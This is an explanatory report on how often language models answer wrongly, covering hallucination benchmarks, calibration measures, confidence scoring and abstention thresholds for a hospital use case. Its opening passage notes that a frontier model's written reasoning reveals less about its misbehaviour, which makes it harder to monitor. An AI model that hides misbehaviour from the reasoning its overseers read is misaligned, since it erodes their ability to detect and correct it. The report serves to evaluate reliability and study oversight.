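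Most of the evidence also comes from open models with 2 to 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their analysis on two models with 27 and 35 billion weights. Anthropic could study Haiku because it owns the weights, but outside researchers cannot run probes on closed models. Reading a frontier model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker substitute for probing it. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

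A located circuit would support a limit without relying wholly on tests if someone could also bound the rest of the network. Split the margin into the circuit's part, C(x), and the contribution of everything else, R(x):

Δ(x) = C(x) + R(x)

If a proof showed that R(x) never exceeds some number B for any prompt in a stated region, then the margin would be negative whenever C(x) fell below −B, and an abstaining token would lead. Nguyen and colleagues show that the circuit largely reproduces the sign of the margin on their test questions. This is evidence that R(x) is usually small on those questions, but it does not establish a maximum. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied. They warn that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only weak evidence of safety, because the method could easily miss one.

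Even a proven bound on R(x) would guarantee only that the model abstains when the circuit's signal is strong enough. Limiting false answers would also require showing that the signal is that strong whenever the answer would be false. The results on familiar subjects are evidence against this, because recalled falsehoods and recalled facts look much alike inside the models studied.

Copying from a correct table is a more promising target than truth, and it would also reduce the number of trials a test needs. Researchers would have to identify activations that show the model is copying an entry. They would also have to prove that whenever those activations are present, the model reproduces the right entry and no other part of the network can override it. A hospital could then check the activations for each answer, accept the answers the proof covers and send the rest to a pharmacist.

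## How often current models answer wrongly, and on which questions

Nobody can yet work out an error rate from a model's weights, so the best figures come from tests run on many models under the same conditions. One of the most useful is AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, getting 68% of the questions right and about 22% wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right but only about 5% wrong.

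### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced this set with version 1.1, removing questions that were already public or had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting faulty ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average as a result.

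Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, which the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The test is closed-book, meaning that models have no search engine or other tools and must answer from what their weights contain. They write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and they may decline. Each response counts as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the main measures as follows:

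accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 · (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores 0. A guess with probability *q* of being right changes the expected number of points by *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, so guessing raises the expected score only when *q* is above ½. But on most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score.

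### One set of answers, two measures of error

At the start of November 2026, Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The difference, 22%, is its error rate, the share of all questions it answered wrongly. Its hallucination rate is about 69%, because that rate counts the same wrong answers as a share of only the 32% of questions it didn't get right. Reading the 69% as the share of all answers that are false would overstate the problem about threefold.

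Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *a* is the model's accuracy, then *a* − 0.11 · (1 − *a*) = 0.54, so it answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its accuracy on version 1.1 can't have been much above 48%, because it gave so few wrong answers that a higher accuracy would have put its net score above Fable 5.1's and in the top three. At 48%, it would have answered about 2% of all questions wrongly. More complete figures are available for the older version of the test. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* gives Argon an accuracy of 51% and a hallucination rate of 15%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%.

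The table combines these published figures with others calculated from them. Rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Model (test version) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra (v1) | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 44 |
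| Gemini 4 Argon (v1) | 51% | 7% | 42% | 15% | 44 |

On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, Argon the lowest hallucination rate and Carbon the highest net score. Astra and Argon, in the last two rows, tied at a net score of 44, but over 1,000 questions Astra would give about 120 more right answers than Argon and about 115 more wrong ones. The net score hides this difference because each wrong answer cancels out one right answer. If a hospital decided that one wrong answer cancels out three right ones, Astra would score about 6 and Argon about 29.

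Ranking by hallucination rate alone has the opposite flaw, because a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion weights, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%.

A low net score can also make a model seem to answer wrongly more often than it does. Carbon scored 54, losing about 37 of the missing 46 points by declining or giving partial answers and only about 9 by being wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes the score as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable, but Carbon's main limitation on these questions was how much it could answer.

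Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Astra's hallucination rate is 59%, so one of the most accurate models still answers wrongly more often than not when it doesn't have the right answer. The rate for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol is 55%. If second place means that Astra at least matched Fable 5.1's 68% accuracy, it answers no more than about 19% of all questions wrongly.

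But models have improved a great deal in a year. When the test was new, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In April 2026, the highest accuracy on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%.

None of these error rates can serve as an operating limit for a hospital, because they may not carry over to the questions its staff ask. Artificial Analysis picks hard questions and drops those that have become easy. The rates are precise enough to compare models, since with 3,000 questions, chance alone could shift a rate of 22% by only about 1.5 percentage points either way.

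### Easy questions and consistent answers

Models also make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such prompts, assembled at Google. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote new starting prompts and kept only those that at least one of five models failed at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that each task was simple and that a failure would look absurd. Each starting prompt belongs to a family of four closely related prompts.

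The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some drop is unavoidable, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four prompts in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors were independent.

The failures were mostly lapses, since the same five models solved every family at least once. The gap was far wider among weaker models, one of which solved about 99% of the families at least once but only 19% consistently. A user who gets one good answer therefore knows that the model can answer the question, but not that it will do so every time.

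Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. A hospital that wants a model to read photographs or scanned charts should therefore test that use separately, because a good result on typed questions may not carry over.

The percentages probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers chose prompts that at least one model had already answered wrongly. They chose them in May and June 2026, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test in the six months before its release on 24 November.

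### Questions that provoke confident errors

Rare facts remain difficult even for models that reason very well. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions. Extended reasoning can't supply a fact that the weights don't contain. On AA-Omniscience, raising Fable 5.1's reasoning effort from the second-highest setting to the highest increased its accuracy only from 67% to 68%.

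Size seems to help models recall facts, but it doesn't reliably make them more cautious. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that xAI's Grok 4 might owe its lead in accuracy to its 3 trillion weights. But Jackson and colleagues report that Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64%, and that GPT-5, with the same accuracy of 39%, had a rate of 81%. GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much per token as GPT-6.2 Sol and has a slightly higher hallucination rate.

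Errors about rare facts can be close enough to the truth to look right. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) tested models on historical economic statistics. The models recalled some recent figures precisely but did worse on older ones. They mixed the first published value of a statistic with later revisions, and figures for one period with those for neighbouring periods. An economist would find such an answer plausible and would have to look up the original release to discover the error.

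Models make a different kind of error when they accept a false premise from the user or from a bad source. An earlier section described models that computed answers to questions with impossible premises. In a medical example, a researcher invented an eye disease called bixonimania and posted two obviously fake papers about it online. According to the blog post *Bixonimania; fictional diseases have been around a lot longer than AI*, Google's Gemini then told users that blue light caused the disease, and the search assistant Perplexity put its prevalence at one in 90,000. Some chatbots mentioned it even when users had asked only about darkened eyelids. A 2026 study of 20 models by Omar and colleagues, cited in the post, found that models were more likely to elaborate on false medical information when it looked like a professional document, such as a hospital discharge note, than when it looked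 like a social media post.

Models may also repeat claims that scientists have withdrawn. Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes a 2025 study in which Mike Thelwall's team gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 217 retracted or discredited articles and asked it to rate each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned a retraction or serious concerns. The researchers hadn't asked about retractions, so this shows only an omission. But when they asked directly whether claims from retracted articles were true, ChatGPT supported the claims at least partly in almost two-thirds of cases and called them false in 1%.

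Missing context can be just as dangerous, because the user may not know that anything is missing. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, points out that file uploads can fail without warning. Hetzscholdt also cites an OpenAI test in which o3, a 2025 model, answered 86.7% of questions about images that the testers had removed. In the more recent study of disturbed questions, models reliably declined when essential information was missing from the text, so this kind of error may have become less common. A hospital can guard against it by having its software, rather than the model, confirm that the file arrived.

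*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) found that models still have difficulty with instructions spread over several turns, although less than they used to. Models have also largely stopped overlooking facts in the middle of a long text and abandoning a correct answer when the user challenges it.

### How long a measured weakness lasts

Those results come from a much larger retest by Queen and Zou at Stanford University. They repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the results and compared the trend's value on 30 September 2026 with the original effect. They call a finding "expired" if at most a fifth of the original effect remains.

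| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | miscounting letters, inventing references |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | errors in niche subjects, invented software packages |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | praise that follows the user's preference |

The average life of a finding was about 16 months from publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*.

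The fall in errors is clearest for invented references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a reference. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate of invented references for the leading models as at or approaching zero.

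This pattern fits Kalai and Vempala's conclusion that there is no statistical reason for models to invent references. Errors in niche subjects have become less common but have not disappeared, as one would expect if they concern facts that appear in the training text once or not at all.

An error rate can count as "expired" by Queen and Zou's definition and still be unsafe. A 55% rate of invented references would count as expired once the trend fell to 11%, which is still higher than any law firm could accept. The trend also describes the models as a group, and some individual models still invent references.

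The rate also depends on what users ask for. Researchers at Nankai and Tsinghua universities had 13 models produce 375,440 references across 40 fields of computer science, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어*. The share of fake references ranged from 14% to 95% across models, and was 51% for GPT-5 and 22% for Claude 4. Among references dated 2025, almost 99% were fake, probably because many of the real papers were too recent to be in the training data. The best models in the Stanford retest are newer and had a different task, so the results don't conflict. But Queen and Zou's success with one set of prompts doesn't guarantee that the newest models would do as well on very recent papers.

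Old errors also remain in published papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University quoted by UA.News, thinks fabricated references have increased because more people use language models, including older ones.

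An operating limit measured on one model therefore stops being valid when a new model replaces it. The old limit will often be too strict, because the new model makes fewer errors, but it can be too lenient on tasks where the new model is worse. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

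Academic publishing is too slow to keep such limits up to date. Turner's example is a study published in April 2026 that drew general conclusions about AI from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A hospital would do better to keep a private set of questions and test each new version on it before switching. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, that means about 50 hours of checking each time. The hospital could also stay with a tested version, but only while the provider offers it.

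Chip manufacturers have an easier task because millions of chips share one design, and engineers understand how changing it affects timing. A new version of a language model has different weights, and nobody can yet tell from the differences which answers will change.

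## Calibration: whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

An error rate describes a model's answers as a group, but a nurse reading one answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. A confidence score on each answer would help if the scores were calibrated. Formally, a model is calibrated on a set of questions if, for every confidence level *p* that it gives:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p

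Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, and it is separate from accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the example of a model whose confidence is always 70% and that is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone pick out the wrong answers.

### Two measures of calibration

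Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 75 of them are right. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this comparison to answers with different confidence levels. A tester sorts the answers into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, finds the gap in each bin and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

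Here n_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, N is the total number of answers, and confidence_b is the average confidence in the bin. In the example, all the answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score compares each answer's confidence, pᵢ, with its outcome, yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Each right answer in the example adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the sum and each wrong one adds 0.9², or 0.81, which gives an average score of 0.21. If the model had stated 75% every time, it would have scored 0.1875, the lowest, and therefore best, score possible for a single repeated figure. The Brier score therefore rewards a model for stating probabilities that match its accuracy.

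A model can get an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. ECE also depends on how the tester groups answers into confidence bins. The Brier score avoids both problems, but it mixes calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875, the same as someone who is right 75% of the time and always states 75%.

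### Where a confidence score comes from

The network computes token probabilities anyway, so they require no extra computation, but companies often withhold them from customers. A long answer has a low total probability because it has many tokens, so researchers often use the geometric mean per token instead. The main weakness is that these probabilities apply to specific wordings rather than to the meaning they share. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model may put nearly all its probability on Paris being the capital of France, but divide it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence.

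A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens, but the number can be almost meaningless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistants with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The number also depends on how the user phrases the request. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that assistants are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user, so asking a model to rate its own answer is a biased check.

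A third source of a confidence score is agreement among repeated samples. If seven out of ten answers to the same question are "Paris", the confidence is 70%. This method needs only the model's text, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one, and the software must detect when differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy also uses repeated samples. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built on it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If s_c is the share of answers in group *c*:

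semantic entropy = −Σ s_c · log₂ s_c

If a model answers Paris seven times, Rome twice and Berlin once, the entropy of its answers is 1.16 bits. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0 bits, and ten with different meanings give 3.32. A high value suggests that the answer is wrong. Because the value is in bits, a tester must convert it into a probability before checking its calibration. Comparing the answers also takes extra computation, since ten answers form 45 pairs.

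Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to detect only some hallucinations, which they call confabulations. These are arbitrary wrong answers that can change from one sample to the next. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the method as readily usable as a safety gate in clinical work, but such a gate would let through any wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

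### Errors that repeat

Sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, not whether they are true. If a model gives the same wrong dose 99% of the time, there is about a 90% chance that ten samples will all agree. Their semantic entropy is then zero, just as it would be if they all gave the correct dose. More samples would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives the wrong dose.

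In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors by drawing 15 samples for each question a model had answered wrongly. They called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the original answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy separated correct answers well from errors that were not self-consistent, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, around or below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The definition largely guarantees this failure, because it selects errors whose samples do not vary in meaning.

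More worryingly, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, even though they made far fewer inconsistent errors. Even probes were worse at detecting self-consistent errors than inconsistent ones.

A second model can help, because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a probe on a second model's activations improved detection of these errors in every comparison. However, the 34-model clinical study described earlier found that models often gave the same wrong answer on the riskiest questions, where a second opinion would matter most.

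### What post-training does to confidence

Base models are often well calibrated, although nobody trains them for it directly. Nakkiran and colleagues argue, much like the earlier argument about the calibration gap, that training makes any simple adjustment that lowers the loss. If a model gives an answer 70% of the probability on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, it can lower the loss by reducing the probability of every wording of that answer. To do this, the model must be able to predict which answer it will reach before it writes the first token.

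Their experiments with models of up to 70 billion weights fit this account. They measured confidence by how much a model's sampled answers agreed in meaning. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned in writing first, which makes the final answer harder to predict at the start. Assistants were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer.

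OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had already documented how post-training affected calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using 22,267 factual questions, on five base models and the assistants built from them. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, assistant | Wrong at 95%+ confidence, base | Wrong at 95%+ confidence, assistant |
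|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

The assistants were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than the base models, which explains part of the rise in ECE. Sampling also became less useful for detecting errors. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question an assistant had confidently got wrong, 68.4% of these errors recurred unchanged. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for assistants.

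The chat format in which assistants receive questions plays a larger role in their overconfidence than Huang and colleagues conclude. They attribute most of it to changes in the weights, but when they gave three assistants the same plain prompts as the base models, between 49% and 85% of the additional confident errors disappeared. Even then, the assistants made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

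The type of post-training also matters. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict example answers and uses the same kind of loss as base training, so it still penalises misplaced confidence. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the outcome. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right, the only alternative has a 40% chance, and the model picks the first with probability *q*:

expected reward = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

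The reward is highest at *q* = 1, so training pushes the model towards complete certainty in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. Two experiments fit this reasoning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the same data with different methods, and found that calibration was good after supervised fine-tuning but worse after reinforcement learning. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning produced the larger gain in accuracy but left the models overconfident.

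For models that reason in writing, the usefulness of a confidence score also depends on when it is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of one 7-billion-weight model on the same mathematics problems. They measured confidence before, during and after the reasoning, by how strongly the token probabilities favoured a few candidates. They tested whether the scores helped to rank problems or answers, not whether they matched accuracy.

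Before reasoning, the version trained by reinforcement learning had an average AUROC of 0.32 for predicting which problems it would solve, which is worse than guessing because it was more confident on the problems it later failed. After reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of the three. Taking a majority vote among only the most confident tenth of its solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%.

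The same filter lowered accuracy for the other two versions. One had learned from a larger model's token-by-token corrections to its attempts. Its confidence was informative early in the reasoning, but later was higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. A hospital that tests confidence scores at one stage of the reasoning therefore cannot assume that they work at another.

Developers can partly restore a model's calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) used further training to reduce expected calibration error (ECE) from between 14% and 20% to as little as 2.4%. Huang and colleagues limited how far training could raise one answer's score above another's, which reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with standard training. Remedies applied after training, such as cautious prompts and self-correction, removed at most about 8% of these errors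 while preserving 97% of the correct answers.

### Measurements on recent models

Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside tests of the confidence that models state in their answers. These tests don't require access to token probabilities.

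ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. But five models scored worse than the 0.1875 of a blind guesser who always states 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 even though it was one of Google's newest models.

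The gaps between confidence and accuracy are larger on harder questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models on 2,500 expert-level questions and reports a calibration error similar to ECE, except that it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. One model has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best performers on ConfidenceBench, has almost the same accuracy, 46.4%, but an error of 51 points. At that accuracy, a model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have an error of about 54 points, so Gemini's stated confidence gave almost no warning of its mistakes.

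When the exam first appeared, models had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. The most accurate model on the leaderboard now gets 54.8% right, with a calibration error of 39 points. Much of the drop in error comes from the higher accuracy, because a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident. At 54.8% accuracy, even a model that was fully confident in every answer would have an error of only about 45 points.

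*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on factual questions. In the standard version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers in the top confidence band, with an average stated confidence of 98.5%. At that confidence, about two should have been wrong, but about 21 were. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the standard version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find.

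Models also misjudge what they will be able to do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved about 10% of them. Choosing problems by the model's own estimates favours those where it overestimates its chances, so the gap might be smaller on problems that someone else picked.

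### How readers respond to confident wording

Most users never see a probability, so they judge an answer partly by how it sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants saw a geography question and the opening words of a model's reply, such as "It is most likely". They then chose whether to use the reply or look up the answer later. In every language tested, they relied more on strongly worded replies than on moderate or weak ones.

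*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations also made users more confident, even when the added text did not make the answers more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence helped users tell right answers from wrong ones. But this remedy depends on the internal confidence being informative, which it often isn't for repeated errors.

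People are also more confident in their own decisions when an AI system is more certain. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the system was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. Whether the system's advice was correct had less effect on their confidence.

### Why good average calibration is not an operating limit

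Even a model that passes every test above could mislead a hospital. Suppose it answers 50 questions on each of two topics, always with 90% confidence.

| Topic | Stated confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common drugs | 90% | 50 of 50 (100%) | 10 points too low |
| Rare drugs | 90% | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 points too high |
| Both | 90% | 90 of 100 (90%) | none |

The two gaps cancel, so the model has an ECE of zero. If a share *w* of a ward's questions concerns rare drugs, the ward's error rate is 0.2*w*, which can range from 0% to 20% while the stated confidence stays at 90%. A specialist clinic that asks only about rare drugs would get wrong answers 20% of the time, twice the rate expected from the stated confidence.

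Real models are uneven in the same way. On ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there. Huang and colleagues found that assistants made confident errors most often on fairly obscure subjects, those with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month.

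Once the hospital knows that rare drugs are the problem, it can test the model on them separately and correct the confidence scores. But it is hard to know which groups to check. Errors might depend on the drug's rarity, the patient's age, the wording of the question or a combination of these. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups, and testing 50 answers in each would take 51,200 questions.

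Chance would also produce false alarms. Even if the model were right exactly 90% of the time in every group, about 25 of the 1,024 groups would have 40 or fewer right answers out of 50. The hospital would have to retest those groups to find out which had real problems, and it would still miss any weakness that its ten features didn't capture. If the hospital knew what drives the errors, it could work out which few groups to test.

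## Abstention: answering only above a confidence threshold

Even an imperfect confidence score can help a hospital if software shows an answer only when the model's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise replies "I don't know". Raising the threshold lowers the error rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, but it also lowers coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. A nurse who reads an answer also needs to know the error among answers, the share of shown answers that are wrong. If a system answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 4 wrong, its coverage is 40%, its error rate is 4% and its error among answers is 10%.

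### A scoring rule that makes abstention pay

So that tests stop rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose a rule in which the cost of a wrong answer depends on a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, then:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the right-hand side by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when *p* exceeds *t*.

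With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The expected score from answering is 0.95 − 0.05 · 9 = 0.5 points at 95% confidence and 0.8 − 0.2 · 9 = −1 at 80% confidence. A threshold of *t* = 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, and *t* = 0 gives ordinary grading.

A hospital could work out *t* from its own estimates of staff time and the harm from a wrong answer. Suppose a pharmacist needs 5 minutes to answer a question, and the hospital considers a wrong answer as bad as losing 500 minutes. Showing the model's answer is then as bad as losing 500 · (1 − *p*) minutes on average, which is below 5 only when *p* is above 0.99.

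Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the confidence threshold in the prompt, so that a single model can do well at every threshold by answering only when it is confident enough. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores best at some thresholds and one that guesses more scores best at others. Some human exams, such as India's engineering entrance exam, already tell test-takers the penalties.

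The average score on a test is coverage · (*a* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), where *a* is the share of the given answers that are right. A model with a negative score would therefore have done better by never answering. In their Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as *t* rose, but all four had negative scores at 0.75 and 0.9. When told to answer only above 90% confidence, each model was right on fewer than 90% of the questions it answered.

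### Whether models obey a stated threshold

A model might abstain more because of the prompt's wording rather than the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) separated the two effects. The main experiment tested four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion weights, each at three stages of post-training, for a total of 12 versions. They answered 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The prompts stated Kalai and colleagues' rule with thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. For 500 of the questions, Moon also tested adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

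| Average abstention rate | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line greatly increased abstention, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 did not. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points as the threshold rose. The models declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and on 40% for the worst model. No fixed estimate of confidence could justify this. Without the line, all 12 versions scored worse at *t* = 0.75 than a program that never answers.

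The models might have failed because they estimated their chances of being right poorly, so Moon also supplied the probability. The prompt included the model's earlier answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to estimate their own chances of being right with the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

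Moon tested only models with up to 32 billion weights, and the frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did at least respond in the right direction. But neither experiment supports using a stated threshold as a limit, because asking a model for 90% confidence does not produce answers that are right 90% of the time.

### Abstention that the prompt produces

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that adding a third option to true-or-false questions can make models abstain. They gave three commercial models logic questions whose answers were always true or false. Adding "Unknown" as an option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had almost the same effect. One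 model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The effect nearly disappeared on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options.

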